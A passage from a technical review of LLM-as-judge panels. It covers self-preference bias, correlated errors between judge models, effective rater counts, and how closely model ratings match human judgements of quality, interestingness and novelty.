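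More objective criteria don't solve the problem either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass its own code as an unrelated model's. But such mistakes were rare, as 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on code were correct.

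On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself over 4 extra points out of 100, after the researchers adjusted for its general leniency. The Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or each other on that benchmark. *Play Favorites* (2025), which controlled for text quality, found that GPT and Claude judges tended to favor other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

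Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from five families reduced self-preference on the objective criteria but didn't eliminate it. Including accurate judges helped more than including different families, so adding a weak model just because it comes from another company may not be worthwhile.

### Evidence that favoritism is weaker than it looks

A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge still picks the wrong answer just as often, favoritism can't explain its choice.

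On a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4%, 23.3 points more than it gave other models'. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after correcting for how models rated other models' wrong answers. The remaining self-preference was strongest among some larger models and on certain tasks, including following open-ended instructions.

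This criticism could apply in part to the medical study. A model that favors a certain treatment will recommend it in its own answers and give higher scores to other answers that recommend it, whoever wrote them. Comparing several judges on the same answer doesn't rule that out. The reason may not matter much to the user of a panel, though, because a judge that favors its family's style or shares its family's opinions gives that family's work higher scores than other judges do in either case.

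The evidence for favoritism is even weaker on tasks closer to rating interestingness. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues had four models invent uses for everyday objects such as a fork or a paperclip, then score the creativity of all 300 ideas from 1 to 5. None of the models appeared to favor its own ideas. However, these were older models, and the researchers compared averages over small sets of ideas, which could hide a slight preference.

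In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Llama judge preferred their own family's feedback 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than other judges did. A Qwen judge preferred its own family's 2.8 points less often. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the judges of their health answers for favoritism and found no significant effect for any of the three models that wrote the answers.

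These differences may be partly due to length. The uses for everyday objects were about five words long, which leaves little room for a recognizable style, whereas a full medical answer has a structure, a tone and a choice of evidence. The hypotheses in model diffing are also short, usually a single sentence, so favoritism may be less of a problem there than in the medical study, though nobody has tested this directly.

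The panel of Kempf and colleagues includes no model from Gemini, the family that wrote the hypotheses, so no rater scores text from its own family. All three raters could still prefer machine-written text in general, but that would raise both tools' scores.

A Gemini rater might not have distorted the comparison much either. Gemini worded the hypotheses from both tools, so any bias toward its own text would have raised both tools' scores, much as leniency does. That bias would have mattered if the researchers had compared these hypotheses with ones written by people or by another model.

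Gemini 2.5 Flash checks the frequency and accuracy of hypotheses it wrote itself. If it is biased toward confirming its own descriptions, it may find the behavior in more responses than another judge would, which would raise the frequency. Accuracy is better protected from this bias because Kempf and colleagues do not tell the judge which of the two models is supposed to show the behavior.

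## How errors shared between models limit a panel

Averaging can't remove an error that every model in a panel makes on the same item. Researchers estimate how much error the models share by measuring how strongly their errors correlate. They then convert that correlation into an effective number of raters, which is the number of independent raters whose average would be as precise as the panel's.

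### Counting effective raters

Suppose the errors of k raters all have the same variance, V, and any two raters' errors have an average correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho). The variance of the panel's average error is then

V × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k.

With n independent raters, the variance would be V/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of raters = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

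The effective number of raters is 3 / 1.78, or about 1.7, for three raters with a correlation of 0.39, and 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2, for nine. As a panel grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. The table shows how quickly panels approach the ceiling at three levels of correlation.

| Raters | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.44 | 1.18 |
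| 3 | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.32 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 | 1.36 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.56 | 1.43 |

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.39, going from three models to nine triples the cost but adds only half an effective rater. Keeping three models and halving the correlation would add about as much.

Leniency doesn't affect the correlation, so a panel can have a high effective number and still score everything too high.

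### Nine models, about two votes

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families on four datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose which of two explanations better fits a pair of events. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of these three datasets, each labeled by 100 people, and counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. The fourth test used 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is known to be better.

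| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single model beat the panel on three datasets and practically tied with it on MNLI. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made little difference.

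All nine models were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. On 29 of the 51, they chose the same wrong label. As a result, the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. A model that gives the same answer as a large minority of people is counted as wrong, though its answer may be reasonable. Measuring errors in ratings of interestingness would raise the same problem.

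Models could also fail together because some items are hard. To test this, Kohli simulated judges that made independent errors but did worse on items that divided people. The simulated panel got about 94% of MNLI items right, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty. However, this method measures difficulty by human disagreement, so it doesn't account for items that are easy for people but hard for every model.

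Rewording the prompt, listing the labels in a different order or raising the temperature hardly changed the effective number of votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94 and made the panel less accurate. For comparison, ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) formed juries by asking one model to compare the same two responses several times at a temperature of 0.7. On a benchmark of comparisons designed to be tricky, the error correlation between repeated answers was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula, five answers from a Qwen3 model are equivalent to about 1.0 independent answers, and five from a MiniMax model are equivalent to about 1.3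 to 1.4.

The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one answer, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because this model did worse than a coin toss, it is a poor test of how much voting can help, but the other juries showed the same problem. Predictions that assumed independent errors differed from the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that used the measured correlation. Juries that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would be if their errors were independent.

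### Why the effective number depends on the target

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tests 32 models from ten developers on the same three kinds of sentence problems. Its answer depends on the method used to compare the panel with people.

Suppose that 60% of people choose label A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C, and that every model in the panel chooses A. If the target is the most common label, the panel has made no error. If the target is the full split of opinion, the panel has missed the 40% of people who chose something else. Its squared distance from the human split is

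0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26.

One randomly chosen person's label has an expected squared distance of 0.54, and averaging the labels of n people divides this by n. The unanimous panel has a squared distance of 0.26, so it is about as accurate as the average of two people's labels (0.54 / 0.26 ≈ 2), however many models it contains. A panel that split 80% to 20% between A and B would have a squared distance of 0.06, making it as accurate as the average of nine people's labels.

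Li, Yu and Li also measured how many different patterns the models' errors follow. They converted this into the number of randomly chosen people whose labels would deviate from the human split in equally varied ways. The table compares the three measures. Its last column comes from a separate test in which a slightly different set of 32 models judged whether 1,000 online comments were toxic.

| What the effective number measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxicity |
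|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of right-or-wrong errors | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Closeness to the human split | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Variety of errors | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The variety measure gives the highest numbers because it ignores whether errors cancel. For example, two panels of four judges might answer yes-or-no questions on which people split evenly. In the first panel, the judges form two pairs whose members always give the same answer, so the panel's result is often lopsided. In the second, the members of each pair always give opposite answers, so the panel splits evenly on every question, as people do. The variety measure treats the two panels as equal.

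Closeness to the human split is the most relevant of the three measures for averaged scores because it measures the error of an average. By that measure, panels of 32 models did as well as between two and four people on the sentence problems. Li, Yu and Li estimate that these panels had already reached at least 94% of the value they would have with an unlimited number of similar models.

On toxicity, the most subjective of the four tasks, the panel was equivalent to only one and a half people. However, the researchers deliberately included many comments that people disagreed about, so the lower figure may reflect that choice as well as the subject.

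### Why models make the same mistakes

Shared errors are also common outside these panels. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guesses among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

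Models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be because, as models improve, they stop making their individual mistakes on easy questions, and their remaining errors are on questions that mislead all of them.

Overlapping training data is a likely cause of shared errors. Developers take much of their training text from the same public websites, so their models can learn the same misconceptions. Some developers also train on text that other companies' models wrote, which can pass on those models' habits. Models with different brand names may also be the same underlying model. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers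 knew of no public connection between them.

Later training may also make models more alike. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it to give answers that people like. If developers reward similar qualities, such as a cautious tone or a tidy structure, their models may all give higher scores to texts with those qualities.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is often cited as evidence of this kind of convergence. The researchers sent 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers suggested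 shared data and machine-written training text as possible causes but did not test either.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated responses are a weak comparison, because any two sensible answers to one request will have a lot in common. They looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for very similar responses. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so a shared request does not explain all of the similarity. People have also compared time to a river for thousands of years, but neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

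Evidence from ratings is more useful here than evidence from writing, because models that write similarly may still rate differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three LLMs on scoring essays, conversations and chatbot replies, using rubrics with several ordered levels. It also tested Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each permitted score and writes no text. On all seven sets of material with such rubrics, the four models agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. For chatbot replies, average agreement was 0.66 between models and 0.31 between models and people, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes larger disagreements more heavily.

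Jev made many of the same mistakes as the LLMs, despite working differently. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLMs gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors had been independent.

Part of this may come from the rubrics rather than the models. The researchers wrote the rubrics for the models, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's original guidelines. On six of the seven sets, all four models gave lower average scores than people did, which could happen if people followed conventions that the rubrics left out.

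### When averaging still helps

These results seem to conflict with studies in which panels did better than single judges. Part of the explanation is that a panel can beat a typical model and still lose to the best one. The table shows this for the 32 models that Li, Yu and Li tested.

| Dataset | Average model | Majority vote of 32 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66.0% | 68.6% | 72.0% |
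| SNLI | 81.2% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| AlphaNLI | 90.6% | 93.0% | 93.5% |

The panel beat the average model by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, but beat the best model only on SNLI. Kohli's panel similarly scored 72.0% on MNLI, compared with 67.5% for its average member. Verga and colleagues' panel of small models did better than GPT-4, but they mostly compared it with that one judge.

A researcher needs correct labels to identify the best model, and the best model on one task may be poor on another. Grok 4.6 was the most accurate of the 32 models on AlphaNLI and the least accurate on MNLI. Without labels, it is fairer to compare the panel with whichever model the researcher would otherwise have picked.

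Majority votes also behave differently from averages. Suppose three judges answer five yes-or-no questions. All three get the first two right, and each gets a different one of the other three right. Each judge is right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 40% of the time because it gets the last three questions wrong.

An average of scores can't do worse than its typical member in this way, at least in squared error. For any item,

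squared error of the average = average squared error of the raters − variance of their scores.

If the target is 3 and the raters give 2, 3 and 5, their squared errors are 1, 0 and 4, which average 1.67. The variance of their scores is 1.56. Their mean score is 3.33, and its squared error is 0.11, which equals the average squared error minus the variance. The mean score does much better than the typical rater, although the rater who gave a 3 was exactly right. If all three had given a 5, the variance would be zero and averaging would not reduce the error.

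Adding a weak model to a panel is riskier when the models' errors are correlated. If two raters' errors are independent, the weaker rater can have up to three times the error variance of the better one before their average does worse than the better rater alone. That limit falls to about 1.9 times at a correlation of 0.39 and 1.4 times at 0.70.

A panel can be useful even when its effective number of judges is low. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, had seven models check product details on shopping pages, such as whether a laptop stand is silver. They gave each model three prompts, which made 21 judges. The average error correlation was 0.36, which makes the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. But no single judge did better than their majority vote, which agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers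 accepted most labels without human review when the vote matched the original label. In a sample of 400 of those labels, an expert overturned 3%.

### Choosing the members

Scarinci and colleagues found that three models from different families, with one prompt each, were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. This result supports using different models but doesn't show that they need to come from different companies.

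The evidence for mixing models from different companies is weaker. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation on MNLI was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all between companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60) and with GPT-4o (0.59). Li, Yu and Li compared random panels of nine models with panels of nine models from different families. The mixed panels scored at most 0.11 people higher on the variety measure.

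Even when a mixed panel does lower the correlation, accuracy may matter more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%.

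Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 real models, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs.

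Choosing the most accurate individual models doesn't produce the best panel, because they may make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li tested every possible panel of five or seven models on the three sentence datasets and on toxicity. In all eight cases, some other panel was both more accurate and more varied than the panel of the most accurate individual models. Replacing one or two members of that panel was enough to produce a panel that was better in both respects.

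On SNLI, for example, the panel of the five most accurate models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked first, and Qwen3.8-max, which ranked fourth. Replacing these two with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked 30th and last out of 32, raised the panel's accuracy by 0.25 percentage points and improved its closeness to the human split from the equivalent of 2.5 people to 3.3. Gemini and Qwen were more accurate individually, but their errors mostly repeated those of the other three members.

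The researchers chose these panels from thousands of candidates and measured them on the same items, so some of the improvement is probably luck. A gain of 0.25 points could easily disappear on new items. The swaps also required human labels to show which models made the same errors. The swaps are a good reason to test a panel's members together, but not to add weak models at random.

### What carries over to scores from 1 to 5

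The formula for the effective number applies directly to averaged scores because it describes the variance of an average. The correlation found in these studies may not apply to scores, however, because most of them used labels or yes-or-no verdicts, and giving a finding a 3 instead of a 4 is a different kind of error from choosing the wrong label.

The closest estimate for scores comes from Kim and colleagues, who had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions and compared the scores with their own ratings of 450 of the pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent raters, and their average has a typical error about 12% smaller than one model's. The reduction would be 23% if the correlation were 0.39 and 42% if the errors were independent.

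The figure of 0.65 may be too high, because mistakes or unusual opinions in the human ratings look like errors that all the models share. If a person gives a 5 to a résumé that most people would give a 3, every model that gives it a 3 seems to be two points too low.

Noise in human ratings can make the models' errors look much more correlated than they are. In the earlier made-up example, the models' errors had a variance of 0.60, of which 0.20 was shared, so their correlation was 0.33. Suppose the target is a group's average opinion, but the researcher has only one person's rating of each item, and that rating varies around the group's average with a variance of 0.60. The models' apparent error variance is then 1.20, of which 0.80 seems to be shared, and the apparent correlation doubles to 0.67. If the researcher used the average of 25 people's ratings instead, it would be 0.36.

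None of these studies measured error correlations for ratings of interestingness or abstraction. Calculating them for the panel of Kempf and colleagues would require the three models' separate scores and human ratings to compare them with, and neither is available. The three are all strong general-purpose models, which tend to make more similar errors, but they could differ on short descriptions of model behavior in ways that they don't on multiple-choice questions.

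How often models agree doesn't show whether they share errors, because two models that agree may both be right. In the grading-scale study by Li and colleagues, panels of models agreed closely when rating sentence similarity and toxicity, but much less when rating the quality of chatbot answers and summaries. Averaging can cancel out more error when models disagree more, but the models could still share a preference for, say, findings that mention safety.

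To measure the correlation, several people would need to rate a few hundred findings, since Kohli's estimates became stable after about 200 to 300 items. Jiang, Chai and colleagues have collected similar ratings for chatbot responses, with 25 people rating the quality of each of 750 responses from 1 to 5. Such ratings of model-diffing hypotheses would show whether a three-model panel is closer in value to one independent rater or to three.

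## Whether the average matches human judgement

Checking whether a panel's scores match human judgement requires having people and models rate the same items. Several studies have done this for subjective properties, but none for model diffing.

### Agreement with people and agreement between models

Mukherjee and colleagues, who tested calibration examples on health answers, also had five models rate a second set of chatbot answers, to questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each of the 1,182 answers, which let the researchers compare agreement between two people, between two models, and between a model and a person.

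People and models rated three properties: task quality, the acceptability of the language, and the presence of hallucinations (made-up content). Task quality is whether an answer meets requirements that a reader can check. The researchers treat task quality as objective and the other two as subjective. The table gives average Pearson correlations.

| Property | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
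|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On the subjective properties, models agreed with one another about as much as people did. But on language, agreement between a model and a person was only 58% as high as agreement between two people. It was 66% as high on hallucinations and 88% as high on task quality. The models seem to share a standard that differs from the human one, so agreement within each group doesn't show that a model can replace a person.

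Calling hallucinations subjective is odd, because an answer either makes something up or doesn't. Raters may disagree about them because they don't know the facts, rather than because their tastes differ. The study included only one objective property, so the contrast could also have some other cause. The gap between the models' agreement with one another and their agreement with people also varied a lot by language. It was 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

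The gap between the models' agreement with each other and their agreement with people was even larger for the health answers. When models and people chose the better of two answers, agreement (kappa) was 0.445 between models and 0.128 between models and people.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

A correlation of 0.36 between two people is low, and it limits how well any judge can do. Suppose each person's rating is the group's shared opinion plus a personal departure from it. A judge that knew the group's opinion perfectly would still miss the personal departures. If two people's ratings have a correlation of h, the judge's correlation with the average of n people can't exceed

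√(n × h / [1 + (n − 1) × h]).

The table shows this ceiling for three levels of human agreement.

| Correlation between two people | Against one person | Against the average of 3 | Against the average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.3 against one person's ratings could be nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on how closely people agree with each other. Researchers can't tell which if they collect only one human rating per item.

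Researchers often report that a model agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. This is a modest achievement when people disagree a lot. If two people's ratings typically correlate at 0.36, a perfect judge of the group's opinion would correlate at 0.60 with one person's ratings. A panel of models that only reaches 0.36 is therefore about as good a judge of the group's opinion as one person.

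The table also shows that correlations rise when ratings are compared with the average of more people, because individual differences partly cancel out. This can make a model look better than it is. On task quality, the five models had an average correlation of 0.418 with one person and 0.519 with the average of all three people. Two people had a correlation of 0.474 with each other. The same ratings therefore make the models seem worse than a person in the first comparison and better in the second.

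A fair comparison measures the model and the person against the same target. Mukherjee and colleagues set aside one of the three people, averaged the other two people's scores, and compared both the models and the person they had set aside with that average.

### What a larger panel adds

The results of this comparison are angles. If you think of each rater's scores as an arrow, two raters whose scores rise and fall together perfectly have arrows at an angle of 0°, and two whose scores are unrelated have arrows at 90°. The cosine of the angle is the correlation, so 60° means a correlation of 0.50 and 75° means 0.26.

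The next table gives the average angle between the scores of model panels of different sizes and the average scores of two people. Smaller angles mean closer agreement. The last column gives the angle for the person who was set aside, and the column for an unlimited panel is an extrapolation.

| Property | 1 model | 2 models | 3 models | 5 models | Unlimited | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
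| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 53.3° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |
| Acceptable language | 75.4° | 71.2° | 69.4° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 67.2° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |

On task quality, the average of two models was already closer to the human average than one person was. On the subjective properties, averaging helped, but the models still matched the human average less well than one person did. For acceptable language, going from one model to three raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.35, while one person reached 0.43. According to the projection, larger panels get close to the level of one person but never reach it.

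The projection is the weakest part of this result. It assumes that each extra model brings about 60% of the improvement that the previous one brought, so the gains soon run out. The usual formula for averaged raters implies a slower decline:

panel's correlation with people = r × √(k / [1 + (k − 1) × s]),

where k is the number of models, r is one model's correlation with people, and s is the correlation between two models' scores. Fitting this formula to the panels of two to five models puts an unlimited panel at about 63° for acceptable language and 62° for hallucinations, slightly better than one person. That would take around ten models for hallucinations and perhaps two or three times as many for language, and the new models could be no more alike than the first five.

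With either projection, the panel is comparable to a single person. The correlations between people imply that the average of two people would be at about 58° on both subjective properties, and no number of these models would reach that. A researcher who already has one human rater would gain more from adding a second than from adding any number of models.

In the formula, as the number of models k grows, the correlation between the panel's average score and human ratings approaches r/√s, where r is the typical correlation between one model and people, and s is the typical correlation between two models. This limit is low when the models agree strongly with one another but weakly with people.

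Rescaling the scores doesn't help either, because the models ranked the answers differently than people did. The models' scores were only about 70% to 80% as spread out as the human scores, but giving them the same distribution changed the angles by at most 0.13°.

The five models in this test included GPT-4 and Grok-4, which was one of the three models that Kempf and colleagues used. GPT-4 is several generations old, so a panel of newer models might do better.

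### Ratings of interestingness

The most direct evidence on interestingness comes from Mishra and colleagues, who compared 12 models with 63 people on maths problems and found R² values from 0.48 to 0.78. Those values come from only 18 problems: eight from American school competitions, a rewritten version of each, and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" Including a problem that nearly everyone finds dull makes a high correlation easier to get. A set of model-diffing hypotheses may contain fewer such obvious cases.

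The best models were also a little further from the ceiling than they seemed. The human benchmark, an R² of 0.72, came from comparing two halves of the group, but the researchers compared the models with the whole group's average, which is less noisy. The usual correction for this suggests that a perfect judge could have reached an R² of about 0.92, compared with the best model's 0.78.

To measure how well models reproduced the variation in people's ratings, Mishra and colleagues compared all the human ratings for each problem with repeated ratings from each model. They calculated the average number of points, on the 0–100 scale, by which one set of ratings would have to move to match the other. The ratings from two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. The closest model, Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, GPT-5 was 21.2 and OpenAI's o3 was 21.9. Part of each distance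 could come from differences in leniency.

Mixing the raw ratings of several models worked much better. A mixture of three Mistral models and o3 was 9.1 points from the human ratings, about the same as the distance between two halves of the human raters. The researchers found this mixture by searching thousands of combinations, but mixtures chosen on some problems did just as well on the others. A mixture of three OpenAI models was 19.6 points from the human ratings.

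This result supports using several models, but it doesn't support averaging them. A mixture keeps every rating, so it can show that half the raters gave a problem 20 and the other half gave it 80. The average is 50 both for that problem and for one that everybody rated 50.

Averaging also can't help if every model in a panel mistakes difficulty for interest, as the reasoning models largely seemed to.

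A second group of raters, 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, rated problems from past Olympiads and gave reasons that difficulty does not capture. Their most common reasons for finding a problem interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needed no sophisticated theorems, and an elegant solution. When asked how important each reason was in general, the competitors gave answers across the whole range from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers for each reason, even over 50 attempts.

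The models matched human ratings less well on problems that other models had written, which matters here because machines also write the hypotheses in model diffing. Three models produced 90 competition problems, and after removing the invalid ones, the researchers had 30 new people rate a selection. No judge's correlation with those people was above 0.34, which was too low to rule out chance. For comparison, an R² of 0.78 on the original problems corresponds to a correlation of 0.88. How well a judge did on the original problems also didn't predict how well it did on the new ones.

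The drop may be partly an artifact of a narrower range of quality, which lowers any correlation. The models' problems were all meant to be interesting, so none was as trivial as "28 + 13". But a panel that rates model-diffing hypotheses faces much the same task, because the tools that write them are also meant to report something worth knowing.

### Novelty and machine-written ideas

Novelty is one criterion in Kempf and colleagues' interestingness rubric, and researchers have tested it more often than interestingness itself. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports the sharpest disagreement between models and experts. The paper introduces RQ-Bench, a collection of 1,434 research questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed the questions from the papers, because authors don't always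 state them outright.

Six models then read the earlier work that shaped each paper and wrote five research questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature. For 50 of the papers, two human experts also compared the paper's question with GPT-5.5's best one, without knowing which was which. The table shows which question each rater found less obvious.

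| Rater | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Both experts preferred the authors' questions to the machine's, but both models scored the machine's higher. Averaging the two models' scores would therefore still put the machine's questions ahead. Bias toward a model's own family can't explain this, since Gemini scored GPT-5.5's questions above ones that Gemini itself had worded.

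The overall preferences are clearer than the verdicts on individual papers. The two experts gave the same verdict 60% of the time, but given their overall preferences, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance. The two models agreed 52% of the time, compared with 47% expected by chance. Two experts and 50 papers are also a small sample. The study shows that models and experts can lean in opposite directions, but it provides little evidence about whether anybody can reliably identify which questions are less obvious.

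The test format also gave GPT-5.5 an advantage. In the models' scoring, it won if any of its five questions beat the authors' single question, and the highest of five noisy scores will often be high by luck. When Gemini scored each question separately, GPT-5.5 won on non-obviousness 44.5% of the time over the whole benchmark, and most of the rest were ties. When Gemini saw the questions together, the figure rose to 79.3%. Kempf and colleagues had their raters score one hypothesis at a time, which may have kept a similar preference from growing.

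The experts objected that many of the machine's questions were phrased like gaps in the literature but were narrow and stayed too close to their source papers. The original rubric didn't cover this, though the judges could detect it when asked. On a separate scale from 0 to 3 for how closely a question was tied to its sources, Gemini gave the authors' questions an average of 0.47 and GPT-5.5's broadest ones 1.35. A rubric for interestingness could also leave out something that matters to experts, and adding more models wouldn't fix that.

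*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, also found that models judge novelty poorly. In it, 26 models proposed hypotheses based on the puzzles in recent papers, mostly in biology and medicine. The papers' authors rated the hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

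Three models then rated hypotheses with the same rubric. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any property, and the best of the three models could search the web. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Explicitly encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

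Each scientist rated hypotheses about their own paper, so nobody knows how well two scientists would have agreed. If the correlation between two scientists' ratings had been as low as 0.10, even a perfect judge's scores would have had a correlation of only 0.32 with one scientist's ratings. Scientists also rated a hypothesis as less novel when it resembled one of their own, and a judge that hasn't seen those hypotheses can't take that into account.

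But the ratings were more predictable than the three models' results suggested. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of pairs of new biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had found more novel. General-purpose judges did close to chance when they scored the hypotheses separately, partly because they often gave both the same score. When they compared the two directly, they were right between 53% and 61% of the time.

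The models also rated machine-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the machine-written ones an average of 7.30 and the scientists' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages were 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists didn't rate their own hypotheses, so this survey can't show that the models were wrong. RQ-Bench is better evidence on that point because its experts judged both kinds without knowing the source.

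### Evidence that strong judges match experts

The models that served as judges in the scientists' survey were old by late 2026, and newer models may do better. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three human experts and five models rate the same 72 AI research ideas on six properties, including importance, novelty and soundness. Averaged over the six properties, the correlation was 0.57 between experts and 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts. Stronger models agreed more closely with the experts, and the weakest, Qwen3.8-27B, had a correlation of 0.43.

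This is the best evidence that a single strong model can rate ideas about as well as an expert, and the experts agreed with each other well enough to make the comparison meaningful. However, a correlation of 0.59 over 72 ideas has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.42 to 0.72, so Astra could be noticeably better or worse than an expert.

Liu and colleagues also don't say whether they compared the models with individual experts or with the experts' average. The average would have been easier for Astra to match. A correlation of 0.59 with the average of three experts would correspond to about 0.50 with one expert, which is below the 0.57 between experts.

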